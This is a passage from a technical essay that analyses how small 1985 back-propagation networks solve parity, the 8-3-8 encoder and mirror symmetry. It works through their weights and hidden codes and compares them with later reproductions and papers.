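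with a plus sign for odd counts and a minus sign for even ones. The ripple has already built the alternation between odd and even into the unit, so the network has no bearing on how few logistic units suffice. For ordinary units the possible savings are limited. *Computing with Almost Optimal Size Neural Networks* proves that with one hidden layer, of threshold or sigmoidal units, the required number grows almost in proportion to N. Halving N is compatible with that result, while a number that grew only like the square root of N would not be.

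### How often training finds the counting solution

The chapter presents the diagram as the basic pattern of the solutions its networks learned, but it includes only one example and does not give the number of runs examined. cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, the parity page of the Sutro Group reproduction, reports less tidy results. Like the 1985 network, its networks have N hidden units and no direct connections, but their inputs are −1 and +1, and their hidden biases are initially spread out in a way that favours counting.

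The four-bit network described there solved the task after 2,308 sweeps. Two of its four hidden units count how many inputs are on. One turns on once about two inputs are on, and the other turns off once about three are. The remaining two are most active, on average, at intermediate counts, but their activity also depends on which inputs are on.

One can still give a rough account of this network. Both counting units have negative weights to the output. When exactly two inputs are on, both units are on, and for any other count only one is, so they push the output down hardest for a count of two. The two irregular units push the output up, but less for counts of zero and four because they are less active there. The output is therefore highest for the odd counts, one and three. This account holds for averages over patterns with the same count, and it doesn't explain why the network gets each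 of the 16 patterns right. One of the irregular units responds to certain patterns at every count, apparently correcting errors that the other three units leave.

cybertronai scored ten random starts on how steadily the hidden units' average activity rose or fell with the count, with 1.0 for a perfectly steady code. Scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.90, with a median of 0.60, and the networks that solved the task scored between 0.45 and 0.90. None reached 1.0, even though the starting biases favoured it. The score can also overstate how steady a code is, because it averages over patterns with the same count and hides differences between them. Ten starts of one program are a small sample, but they make it unlikely that training under these conditions usually produces the clean code of 1985.

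Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma, in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, found a variant of counting in a larger network. They trained networks with 20 hidden units on 12-bit parity, using a modified back-propagation. This algorithm keeps a grid of typical hidden patterns, each labelled with an answer, and adds an error term that pulls the hidden activity for an input towards the nearest typical pattern with the same answer. In the network they analysed, six inputs had positive weights to all hidden units and the other six had negative weights to all of them. The hidden layer thus received the number of active inputs in the first group minus the number in the second. This signed count is odd exactly when the ordinary count is odd, because subtracting a 1 instead of adding it changes the total by 2. The researchers could interpret the hidden layer only after grouping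 the training patterns by their hidden activity and then comparing the signs of the weights.

### Networks trained on 15 of the 16 patterns

The 1985 parity network was trained on all 16 patterns, so its success does not show whether it could classify a new pattern correctly. Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, tested this by removing one randomly chosen pattern from the four-bit task, training networks with between 3 and 80 hidden units on the other 15, and then presenting the missing one. For each size, he collected 20 runs that had learned the 15 patterns almost perfectly. The average error on the missing pattern was clearly worse than guessing at every size.

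Thornton explains that removing a pattern destroys the neutrality of the task. Suppose the missing pattern is 0110, for which the answer is 0. Among the remaining patterns that begin with 0, four have the answer 1 and only three have the answer 0, and the same imbalance appears for each of the other three bits of 0110. If three bits are fixed to match 0110, the only remaining pattern differs in the fourth bit, so its answer is 1. He concludes that back-propagation picks up these associations, which all favour the wrong answer for the missing pattern.

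The errors also indicate that few of Thornton's networks counted the active inputs. A network that used only that count would have learned the right answer for 0110 from the other five patterns with two 1s. It would lack such examples only if the missing pattern were 0000 or 1111, so counting networks should have been right in most runs. This is only indirect evidence about networks trained on all 16 patterns, because the imbalance in the 15 patterns may itself have steered training away from counting.

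The 15 training patterns do not determine the answer for the sixteenth, since a rule that differs from parity only on 0110 fits them equally well. Thornton replies that this is a weak excuse when only one case is missing. But his title is broader than his experiment supports, because he tested only four-bit parity with standard back-propagation. Weijters and colleagues used a modified procedure to train networks on 1,000 of the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings. In nine of ten runs, the networks got about 99% of new strings right, and in the tenth the network stayed at chance. Standard back-propagation did significantly worse on the same strings.

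### Growth of training time with the number of inputs

Tesauro and Janssens measured how long back-propagation takes to learn parity with two to eight inputs. They used 2N hidden units for N inputs so that fewer runs would get stuck, and required every output to be within 0.1 of its target. For up to six inputs, they also searched for the learning rate, momentum and scale of starting weights that gave the shortest average time. Fahlman repeated the task with quickprop, a faster variant of back-propagation. The table's last two columns show the runs from the reproduction's parity page, which used only N hidden units, untuned settings and a limit of 60,000 sweeps.

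| Inputs | Tuned back-propagation: presentations in total | Tuned back-propagation: sweeps | Quickprop: sweeps | Reproduction: runs solved | Reproduction: median sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 | 6 | 3 of 5 | 252 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 2,703 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 | 15 | 3 of 5 | 12,369 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 130 | 22 | 2 of 5 | 18,584 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 310 | 56 | 1 of 5 | 56,220 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 800 | 73 | 0 of 5 | none |
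| 8 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 172 | not run | not run |

In the tuned runs, the total number of presentations grows roughly as $4^N$. Each additional input doubles the length of a sweep, which is unavoidable when a network trains on every pattern, and also roughly doubles the number of sweeps. Quickprop is many times faster, but its number of sweeps still grows by a factor of about 1.8 per input. Each presentation also takes more computation, roughly in proportion to $N^2$, because the network has more weights.

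The growth rate is better established than the individual numbers. Training times varied over many orders of magnitude from run to run, and Tesauro and Janssens needed 10,000 runs per setting to get reliable averages for up to five inputs. For six or more they made only a few hundred, and they give the values for seven and eight as accurate to about 50%. They averaged the speeds of the runs and inverted the result, so a run that never finished counted as speed zero. Fahlman points out that this method gives too much weight to unusually fast runs. For four inputs, the figures are 75 sweeps in the tuned runs, 2,825 in the chapter and a median of 12,369 in the reproduction, so the settings matter far more than adding one input.

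The reproduction's failures at larger sizes may be due to having few spare hidden units or limited training time. The chapter reports trials with up to eight inputs but gives neither success rates nor the number of hidden units in the larger networks, so the two sets of results do not directly conflict.

Tesauro and Janssens concluded that learning high-order tasks by back-propagation was "effectively intractable", although they called their evidence for the growth rate suggestive and not conclusive. A small network can represent parity for any N by using the counting scheme, so the difficulty is in learning it. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang let their learner query the answers for inputs it chose, and it reached 99.7% accuracy on 200-bit parity in half an hour of computing time.

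The starting weights can matter as much as the procedure. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent learns N-bit parity efficiently if the starting weights all have the same size and random signs. This still holds if the weights include random noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but noise of a large enough fixed size prevents efficient learning. (Ordinary networks can efficiently learn parities of a few bits among many.) One possible intuition is that a hidden unit whose incoming weights are all +1 or −1 receives a signed count of the inputs before any training, and whether that count is odd gives the answer. Noise in the weights gives different sums to patterns that would otherwise share a count, so the sums no longer separate odd from even. The proof that noise prevents learning relies on a measure of how well the initial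 gradient lines up with the task.

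## The 8-3-8 encoder: binary codes and codes with half values

In the 8-3-8 encoder task, exactly one of eight input units is on, and the network must turn on the matching one of eight output units. The network therefore has to preserve which input is on, whereas a parity network can discard everything about its input except the number of units that are on. Direct connections from input to output would make the encoder task trivial, so the network has none, and all the information has to pass through three hidden units. The hidden layer must give each input its own code, and the output units must decode it.

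Three hidden units that can only be on or off have 2³ = 8 states, one for each input. N inputs need at least log₂N such units. Rumelhart and colleagues expected their networks to learn this kind of binary code, and they report that the networks often did. But four of the eight codes in the solution they printed contain 0.5.

### Origin in the Boltzmann machine

The task comes from Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski's *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), where they credit the idea to Sanjaya Addanki. They saw it as a simple model of two parts of a parallel system that must communicate over a few shared lines. A Boltzmann machine's connections work in both directions, and its units are always fully on or fully off, with the logistic function giving the probability that a unit is on. Learning strengthens a connection if its two units are on together more often when the training patterns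 fix the visible units than when the network runs freely, and weakens it if they are on together less often. With four patterns and two hidden units, all 250 runs succeeded. The 8-3-8 encoder found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs and seven in the other four. It took a median of 210 learning cycles to find seven codes, but 1,570 to find the eighth. A 40-10-40 encoder, with nearly twice the minimum number of hidden units, reached 98.6% correct.

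The 2026 reproduction includes a Boltzmann version, cybertronai's *8-3-8 encoder*, which also succeeded in 16 of 20 runs. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 2026 program used two methods that Ackley and colleagues did not. It restarted from new random weights whenever it stopped finding new codes, and it added a penalty that pushed each hidden unit towards being on half the time. Without the penalty, it never found more than seven codes.

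### Reading a code from the weights

Only one input is on at a time, so a hidden unit's net input is the weight from that input plus the unit's bias. If this sum is clearly positive, the unit is on for that input, and if it is clearly negative, the unit is off. The unit's eight incoming weights form one column of the weight matrix, so each column gives one bit of each of the eight codes. The weights to different hidden units are independent of each other, so a network can assign any code to any input, except that the code's values can't be exactly 0 or 1.

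The 1985 chapter does not print its encoder's weights, but SNNS (1994), a neural network simulator from Stuttgart, came with an example file containing all 48 weights and 11 biases of a trained 8-3-8 encoder. The encoder's third hidden unit has a bias of −0.10. The table gives that unit's incoming weights and the outputs of all three hidden units, calculated from the file.

| Input on | Weight to third hidden unit | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Third hidden unit | Rounded code |
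|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 011 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 101 |
| 3 | −6.04 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 010 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 001 |
| 5 | −1.99 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 100 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 010 |
| 7 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 110 |
| 8 | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 000 |

The third hidden unit is on for inputs 1, 2 and 4, according to the signs in its column. Reading the other two columns the same way gives the rounded codes, in which inputs 3 and 6 share the code 010 and no input has the code 111. A reader who relied on the rounded codes would conclude that the network confuses inputs 3 and 6.

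The network distinguishes all eight inputs. For each one, the correct output unit reaches at least 0.93 and the others stay at about 0.05 or below. The third hidden unit outputs 0.00 for input 3 and 0.43 for input 6, both of which round to 0. Its weight to output unit 3 is −18.7, so an output of 0.43 subtracts about 8 from that unit's net input. Output unit 3 is therefore at 0.93 for input 3 and at 0.04 for input 6. More than half of the 24 hidden values in the table lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so this network relies heavily on graded values.

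### Why a code with half values works

The chapter's own solution looks tidier. The second column of the next table shows its eight codes. The other two columns give the net inputs of two output units whose weights were chosen by hand to show that the codes can be decoded. Output unit 4 has weights of 4.4, 2.2 and 4.4 from the three hidden units and a bias of −8.8. Output unit 6 has weights of 0, −4.4 and 8.8 and a bias of −6.6.

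| Input on | Hidden code | Net input of output unit 4, bias included | Net input of output unit 6, bias included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −6.6 | −11.0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −2.2 | −11.0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 1 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0, 1 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 0.5 | −6.6 | −2.2 |

Each of the two output units produces 0.9 for its own code and 0.1 or less for the other seven.

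We can see which sets of codes allow this by treating the three hidden values as coordinates, so that each code is a point in a cube. An output unit multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to its bias. The points where this sum is zero form a plane, and the unit is on for points on one side of it and off for points on the other. For the unit to be on for only one code, the plane must separate that code from the other seven.

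This is impossible if the code is a weighted average of other codes, because its net input is then the same weighted average of their net inputs, and an average of negative numbers is negative. So each code must be a corner of the solid that the eight codes span, not a point inside it or in the middle of a face or edge. The condition is also sufficient, because a plane can separate any corner of such a solid from the others.

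The eight corners of the cube meet this condition, which is why a binary code works. The printed code also meets it. The second hidden unit is on in codes 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are the corners of one face of the cube. It is off in the other four codes, which are the midpoints of the edges of the opposite face and form a smaller square, turned by 45 degrees. The solid between the two squares has eight corners, one for each code. A code of 0.5, 1, 0.5 would fail because it is the average of codes 2, 3, 4 and 5.

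The constructed weights also show what the half values do. Output unit 6 depends mainly on whether the third hidden unit is fully on, and not on the first hidden unit, which is 0.5 in the code for input 6. For inputs 7 and 8 the third unit is only at 0.5, which keeps output unit 6 off. Rounding every 0.5 down would give inputs 1 and 8 the same code, and rounding every 0.5 up would give inputs 6 and 7 the same code.

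Rumelhart and colleagues remark that the learning procedure finds such solutions in many cases "even though it has a bias toward extreme values". They attribute this preference to the shape of the logistic function, since larger weights push its output towards 0 or 1. A hidden unit can take an intermediate value only if the incoming weight nearly cancels the unit's bias term or both are moderate.

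### Whether the printed values were exactly one half

In *How can I reproduce a historical neural network result?*, a question on a forum for users of Wolfram software, Elser describes trying to obtain a table like the one in the chapter. His trained encoders eventually reproduced their inputs well with codes that were not binary, but the intermediate values were spread over a wide range instead of clustering at 0.5. The same happened with 16 inputs and four hidden units. He suspects that the values in the 1985 table were rounded to the nearest half.

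The values in the SNNS network are spread out in the same way, which supports him. But the chapter gives values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for another network two tables later, so not all its values are rounded so coarsely. The symmetry of the arrangement also favours exact halves. Moving code 1 from 0.5, 0, 0 towards 0, 0, 0 would bring it closer to code 8 and further from code 7, and moving it the other way would do the reverse, so the midpoint balances the two distances. The explanation holds whether or not the 0.5s are exact, since the codes would still be corners of a solid if the true values were 0.4 or 0.6.

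### How often the rounded codes are distinct

For back-propagation, cybertronai's *8-3-8 backprop encoder* gives results from 30 random starts. All 30 networks reproduced every input, meaning the correct output unit had the largest output. After rounding, 21 had eight distinct codes. In most of the other nine, two inputs shared a code, as in the SNNS network.

The page counts these nine runs as unsolved and describes them as stuck in local minima. The chapter's printed solution disproves the page's claim that the hidden layer can store eight patterns "if and only if" the units saturate towards the corners of the cube. The 1985 network would also fail the page's criterion if its printed values are exact and the program rounds every half in the same direction. The figure of 21 out of 30 measures how often training ends near a binary code, and is not evidence that the other nine networks failed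 to solve the task.

The frequency also depends on the set-up. Networks often stayed at seven distinct codes for thousands of sweeps before the last pair slowly separated, so the limit of 20,000 sweeps affects the count. Making the range of starting weights five times as wide reduced the count to 9 of 30. The program's targets may matter more than its use of cross-entropy, since Elser found the codes about equally far from binary with cross-entropy and with squared error. With targets of 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, the weights keep growing, which tends to push hidden units towards saturation.

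### Encoders with two hidden units

The separating condition applies to any number of hidden units, so it can also show how few an encoder needs. With two hidden units, the codes are points in a square and each output unit defines a line. Each line must separate one code from all the others, so the codes must be the corners of a convex polygon. Such a polygon can have any number of corners, so two hidden units are in principle enough for any N.

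Kruglyak (1990), in *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem*, showed that an N-2-N encoder can be constructed. Phatak et al. (1993), in *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N*, gave another construction and proved that two hidden units are also necessary when N is greater than 2.

One can build an example by spacing the codes evenly around a circle of radius $r$ in the middle of the square. Output unit $k$ has weights that point from the centre towards code $k$. Moving from this code to either of its neighbours lowers the weighted sum by $r(1-\cos(2\pi/N))$ times the length $|w|$ of the pair of weights. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 need net inputs 4.4 apart, so

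$$|w| = \frac{4.4}{r\,(1-\cos(2\pi/N))}$$

For eight inputs on a circle of radius 0.4, the weight vector needs a length of about 38. A binary code with three hidden units needs weights of only ±4.4, which give a length of about 7.6. For 100 inputs on the circle, the length is about 5,600, and neighbouring codes are only 0.025 apart. The required weights grow roughly with the square of N, so using fewer hidden units makes the network depend on very precise hidden values. The two units represent N separate inputs, a small example of what researchers later called superposition in larger networks.

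Log₂N is therefore a minimum only for units that are on or off. SNNS's *encoder.README*, a guide to the simulator's example, calls encoders with log₂N hidden units "tight" and those with fewer "supertight". It suggests trying an 8-2-8 network but does not report the results of training one. It warns that even for tight encoders, training time grows exponentially with N and networks larger than 128-7-128 cause problems.

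A single hidden unit places all codes on a line, where a threshold can isolate only a code at one of the two ends. One hidden unit is therefore too few if every output except the correct one must be off. Stork and Allen (1993), in *How to solve the N-bit encoder problem with just one hidden unit*, seem to contradict this proof, but they use a weaker criterion. Their patent, *Apparatus for a Neural Network One-Out-of-N Encoder/Decoder* (Allen and Stork, 1993), requires only that the correct output be the largest, and a further circuit selects it.

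In one of their designs, the hidden unit has the value $j$ when input $j$ is on, and output unit $k$ has a weight of $k$ and a bias of $-k^2/2$. Its net input is

$$jk - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{j^2}{2} - \frac{(j-k)^2}{2}$$

which is largest when $k=j$, and exceeds the values for the two neighbouring outputs by one half. With four inputs and the third one on, the four net inputs are 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4. The design needs units that respond in a straight line, and the hidden unit has to produce N clearly different values. The patent's first example uses input weights and output biases that grow exponentially, while in this one they grow no faster than $N^2$. The patent counts the narrower range of output values that results as an advantage. Liang et al. (1995), in *How to Solve the N-Bit Encoder Problem with One Hidden Unit*, also published a version with polynomial growth, which they considered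 more practical than Stork's.

### Four patterns through one hidden unit

Rumelhart and colleagues also built a task that on/off hidden units could not have solved. Each of the four two-bit input patterns must turn on a different one of four output units. Both input units connect to a single hidden unit, which connects to a second hidden layer of four units, and only that layer connects to the outputs. The network learned the task after 5,226 presentations with a learning rate of 0.05. Rumelhart and colleagues note that small learning rates make graded values easier to obtain.

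| Inputs | Single hidden unit | Second hidden layer | Output unit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | third |
| 1 1 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | fourth |
| 0 0 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.3 | first |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | second |

The two inputs have large weights of opposite sign to the single hidden unit, so one input alone turns it fully on and the other alone turns it fully off. When neither input is on, the unit receives only its bias, which must be about 0.4 to give a value of 0.6. When both are on, the weights nearly cancel. A value of 0.2 requires a net input of about −1.4, so the two weights must add up to about −1.8. Weights of −6 and +4.2, for example, would give all four values in the table.

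The four values lie on a line, so output units connected directly to the single hidden unit could pick out only the patterns at its ends, 10 and 01. The units in the second hidden layer switch at different points along the line, which turns the four values into four codes that an output unit can each separate from the other three. The output for 00, for instance, has to be on at 0.6 and off at 0, 0.2 and 1. In a hand-constructed example, this output unit has a bias of 4.1, which keeps it on by default, and weights of −6.3 from the second and fourth units of the layer. The second unit turns it off at 0 and 0.2, and the fourth turns it off at 1. At 0.6 the fourth unit is at 0.3, which lowers the net input to 2.2 and leaves the output at 0.9.

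In principle the same method works for any number of patterns, but the hidden values get closer together as patterns are added. The chapter suggests using a linear unit, which could hold more distinguishable values because its output isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1.

cybertronai's *2-bit distributed-to-local with 1-unit bottleneck* reports hidden values of 0.007, 0.167, 0.553 and 0.971, close to those of 1985. But its network lacks the second hidden layer. The outputs can therefore only be ranked, as in Allen and Stork's design, and the page judges success by the largest output. This makes it a different task from the chapter's.

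With back-propagation alone, none of 30 starts succeeded at any of the learning rates and starting ranges tried. In every case the single hidden unit's two input weights became almost equal and opposite, so they cancelled for input 11 and the unit took the same value as for 00. All 30 runs succeeded when the program randomly disturbed the weights each time training stalled. The chapter describes one successful network and does not say how many attempts it took. The second hidden layer may have made this failure easier to avoid, or the successful run may have been lucky.

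### Encoders with unreliable hidden units

A code that uses every available state, or whose patterns differ only slightly, works only if the hidden units are reliable. Judd and Munro, in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, trained encoders whose hidden units randomly misfired. The units' outputs ranged from −1 to +1, and a misfire reversed the sign. The output layer and the learning rule both received the reversed value.

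For a code to remain recognizable after a misfire, it must differ from every other code in several units, so that a version with one error is still closer to the original than to any other code. This requires more hidden units than the minimum. Judd and Munro trained encoders with 16 inputs and 30 hidden units, 100 networks for each probability of misfiring. The average and smallest distances between codes both grew with that probability, until the probability approached one half. Above a probability of 0.25, the smallest distances fell within the theoretical bounds for the best error-correcting codes of that size. In encoders with eight inputs and 30 hidden units, networks trained with more misfires also performed better when units misfired after training.

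Ordinary back-propagation did not spread the codes out in this way, although the networks had room for it. Once the outputs are correct, spreading the codes has no further benefit for training. When Ackley and colleagues gave a Boltzmann machine three hidden units for four patterns, however, it first found four different codes and then always changed them until every two differed in at least two units. Its units switch at random even during normal operation, so noise is a plausible common cause.

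A designer can also protect a trained network against faults by copying its hidden layer. Tchernev, Mulvaney and Phatak (2005) cite a proof that perfect fault tolerance requires at least three copies, and they derive exact lower bounds on the number.

Judd and Munro also found a case in which the hidden layer can hold a good code that the output units cannot decode. Four patterns pass through six hidden units, arranged in two groups of three, and at most one unit in each group misfires. The codes 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111, where 0 and 1 stand for the two signs, protect against these errors because each group repeats one bit three times, so a majority vote within the group recovers the bit.

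A single output unit cannot take both votes. The unit for 000000 must stay on for the nine patterns with one error in each group, such as 100100. It must be off for the six patterns with two 1s in the same group, such as 110000, because each of those is a different code with one error. But each hidden unit is on in exactly one third of the patterns in both sets. The output unit's average net input is therefore the same for both sets, so its net input cannot be positive for all nine patterns and negative for all six. Judd and Munro added a reliable layer of two hidden units before the output, and this 4-6-2-4 network learned the triplicate code and decoded it correctly.

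## Mirror symmetry: two hidden units with balanced weights

A string is mirror-symmetric if it reads the same forwards and backwards, as 101101 does. In the symmetry task, a network receives six bits and should turn its output unit on only for symmetric strings. The six positions form three mirror pairs: first and sixth, second and fifth, third and fourth. A string is symmetric when the two bits in every pair are equal, which is true of 8 of the 64 possible strings.

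Direct connections from input to output cannot detect mirror symmetry. If four of the bits stay at 0 and only one mirror pair varies, the task becomes Hinton's equal-inputs task, which no single unit can solve.

### The weights in the *Nature* letter

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units and no direct connections. It learned the task in 1,425 sweeps, with the weights changing once per sweep. The output unit has a bias of 6.4, and the hidden units have the following weights and biases:

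| Hidden unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Bias | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 | about −1.1 | −8.8 |
| Right | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 | about −1.1 | −8.8 |

The size of the hidden biases also follows from the rest of the network. For a symmetric string the weighted inputs cancel, so each hidden unit receives only its bias. An output of 0.9 then requires both hidden units to have activations of about 0.24, which corresponds to a bias of about −1.2.

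Running four strings through these weights gives the values below, with biases included in the net inputs.

| String | Net input of left and right hidden units | Left hidden unit | Right hidden unit | Net input of output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 (symmetric) | −1.1, −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 100000 | 13.1, −15.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2.4 | 0.08 |
| 010000 | −4.7, 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.92 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
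| 110100 | 2.3, −4.6 | 0.91 | 0.01 | −1.7 | 0.16 |

All eight symmetric strings give exactly the same result as 101101. The hardest asymmetric string is 110100, although all three of its mirror pairs are mismatched. The effects of the three mismatches on the left hidden unit almost cancel, since 14.2 − 3.6 − 7.2 = 3.4.

According to the letter, both hidden units are off for a symmetric string, so the output unit's positive bias keeps it on. For any other string, one hidden unit turns on and turns the output unit off. This is right, but a hidden unit that is "off" still outputs 0.25, so the two together subtract 4.4 from the output unit's net input. Because both have the same weight to the output unit, only the sum of their outputs matters. The output unit is on when that sum is below 6.4/8.8, or about 0.73. The sum is 0.50 for symmetric strings and between 0.92 and 1.00 for all others.

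More negative biases would lower the hidden units' activations for symmetric strings, but they would also make the units harder to turn on. With hidden biases of −3 and everything else unchanged, the network would misclassify 14 of the 56 asymmetric strings. With hidden biases of 0, both units would have activations of 0.5 for symmetric strings and would wrongly turn the output off. The trained biases lie between −3 and 0.

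### How each hidden unit compares the two halves

The two weights in each mirror pair are equal in size and opposite in sign, so two equal bits add nothing to the hidden unit's net input. If the weights did not balance, the eight symmetric strings would give the hidden unit different net inputs, and all of these would have to fall within the narrow range in which neither hidden unit comes on.

Balance ensures that symmetric strings give zero. The sizes of the weights have to ensure that no other string does. Here is what each possible first half of a string contributes to the left hidden unit, from lowest to highest:

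| First half | 010 | 000 | 011 | 001 | 110 | 100 | 111 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | −3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 14.2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |

The eight halves are almost evenly spaced, because the weights 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are close to the ratio 1:2:4. They work like the place values of a three-digit binary number, with one digit counting negatively. The second half, read backwards, contributes the same amounts with the opposite sign, so the hidden unit receives the difference between two positions on this scale. The difference is zero only when the halves match, and is otherwise at least 3.4 in size. The smallest gap is between 001 and 110, which is why 110100 is the hardest string.

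Many asymmetric strings share the same net input. Measured in steps of about 3.6, the difference between the two halves is a whole number from −7 to 7, so the 56 asymmetric strings share the 14 nonzero values. This does no harm, since they all need the same answer. Fourteen of these strings are only one step from zero, and the network would get them wrong with hidden biases of −3.

The left hidden unit turns on when the first half is higher on the scale, and the right hidden unit turns on when the second half is higher. So the network is a larger version of the equal-inputs network with units A and B, but it compares two numbers that each have eight possible values instead of two single bits.

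A single hidden unit with these weights would detect only half of the asymmetric strings. If the verbal account is right, cutting the right unit's connection to the output should therefore produce wrong answers for the 28 strings whose second half is higher on the scale. With the printed weights, the output does rise to about 0.998 for those 28 strings and stays on the correct side of 0.5 for the other 36.

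Without direct connections from the inputs to the output, one hidden unit cannot solve the problem, whatever the weights. The output could only rise or fall steadily with a single weighted sum of the inputs, as in a network without hidden units. With direct connections, one hidden unit is enough, as in the exclusive-or network. In a hand-built version, the direct connections carry the difference between the halves to the output unit. The output unit's net input is 2.2 when the difference is zero and rises by 4.4 for each unit of difference, so negative differences turn the output off. For positive differences, the hidden unit comes on and subtracts 35.2, which is enough to cancel even the largest of them.

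### The version in the chapter

The chapter describes a different network trained on the same task. It needed 1,208 presentations of each string at a learning rate of 0.1. Its weights are about 3.2, 6.3 and 12.5 in size, again close to a 1:2:4 ratio, and the hidden units have weights of −9.4 to the output unit. The largest weights belong to the inner pair of positions, whereas in the letter they belong to the outer pair.

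The order makes no difference to the explanation because the task treats all three mirror pairs alike. There are six ways to assign the three sizes to the pairs. Exchanging the two positions within a pair also leaves the task unchanged and reverses the signs of that pair's weights, which gives eight choices of sign for each order. So there are 48 equivalent networks, or 24 if swapping the two hidden units doesn't count as a difference. In both published networks the signs alternate along the string, but the solution doesn't require this.

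In the chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues mistakenly write that for every nonsymmetric string at least one hidden unit will come on "and turn on the output unit". The weights of −9.4 mean that it turns the output unit off, as the letter correctly states. The error remains in the 1986 printing of *Learning Internal Representations*. Readers can correct it by checking the signs in the diagram, which is one practical benefit of printing the weights next to the explanation.

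Rumelhart and colleagues tried strings of various lengths with various numbers of hidden units and were surprised to find that two hidden units were always enough. They call this solution much more elegant than the one they had previously considered, but don't describe the earlier one. An obvious candidate would use two hidden units for each mirror pair, one to detect 10 and the other to detect 01, and so would need six hidden units for six bits.

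### Why the ratio is 1:2:4

According to the letter, the ratio 1:2:4 ensures that each half of a string sends a unique sum to the hidden units. This is true, but other ratios also work. A ratio works if no combination of one or more of the three sizes, each added or subtracted, equals zero. The ratio 1:2:3 fails because 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The ratio 2:3:4 works because the eight possible halves contribute 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, which are all different.

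The ratio 1:2:4 uses the smallest weights of any ratio that separates the strings. A hidden unit needs a certain minimum net input to come on, so sets of weights should be compared at the same smallest non-zero sum. With that sum fixed at 1, the squares of the weights add up to 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 for 1:2:4 and to 4 + 9 + 16 = 29 for 2:3:4.

No other set does better than 21. The proof is part of a standard argument about sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total. Steinerberger (2022), in *Some Remarks on the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*, sets it out for whole numbers, and it applies equally to fractional weights. The steps for three weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are as follows:

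1. Give each weight a plus or a minus sign in every possible way. This produces eight totals, $\pm a \pm b \pm c$.
2. Any two of these totals differ by twice a non-zero sum of the kind described above, so they are at least 2 apart.
3. The average of the squared totals is $a^2+b^2+c^2$, because the products of different weights cancel when averaged over all signs.
4. Eight numbers that lie symmetrically around zero and at least 2 apart have the smallest average square when they are ±1, ±3, ±5 and ±7. That average is 21.

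Only the weights 1, 2 and 4 produce exactly those eight totals. The largest total must be 7, and reversing the sign of the smallest weight must give the next largest, 5, so the smallest weight is 1. The same reasoning gives 2 for the middle weight, which leaves 4 for the largest. For $n$ mirror pairs the minimum is $(4^n-1)/3$, and the powers of 2 always attain it.

Neither the letter nor the chapter makes this argument, and it does not prove that training must end at 1:2:4. It would explain the result if training tends to reach solutions with small weights. That is a plausible conjecture, because the weights start within ±0.3 and little makes them grow once the outputs are near their targets. The letter describes explicitly shrinking weights only for a different network, which learned family relationships.

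Longer strings would test whether training favours a small sum of squares or a small largest weight. With four mirror pairs, the ratio 3:5:6:7 also separates all the strings. Its largest weight is smaller than that of 1:2:4:8, but its sum of squares is larger, at 119 compared with 85. If training favours a small sum of squares, eight-bit networks should usually end near 1:2:4:8. Three pairs don't allow this test, because 1:2:4 and 2:3:4 have the same largest weight.

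### How often training reaches this solution

The 2026 reproduction, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, trained the same layout from 30 random starts, with inputs of −1 and +1. Its results give some idea of how typical the two published networks are. Twenty runs classified all 64 strings correctly, and 17 of these had balanced weights in a ratio close to 1:2:4. In the run shown in detail, the ratio is 1:1.99:3.97 and the weights in each pair balance to three decimal places.

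In the other three successful runs, one of the two ratios between successive weights was 1.3 to 1.6 instead of 2. Weights in the ratio 2:3:6 would fit that description and separate all the strings, but the page does not list these runs' weights. Training does reach solutions other than 1:2:4, but much less often. This is consistent with the conjecture about small weights but doesn't confirm it.

In the run shown in detail, the error stayed at about 0.054 for 800 to 1,000 sweeps. A network gets this error by giving every string the output 1/8, the proportion of symmetric strings. cybertronai describes the output at this stage as close to 0, but that would give an error of about 0.0625. During this plateau, the weights of different pairs were similar in size. Once the network began to classify symmetric strings correctly, the ratios reached 2 within about 50 sweeps, so the 1:2:4 pattern did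 not come from a long refinement after the network had solved the task.

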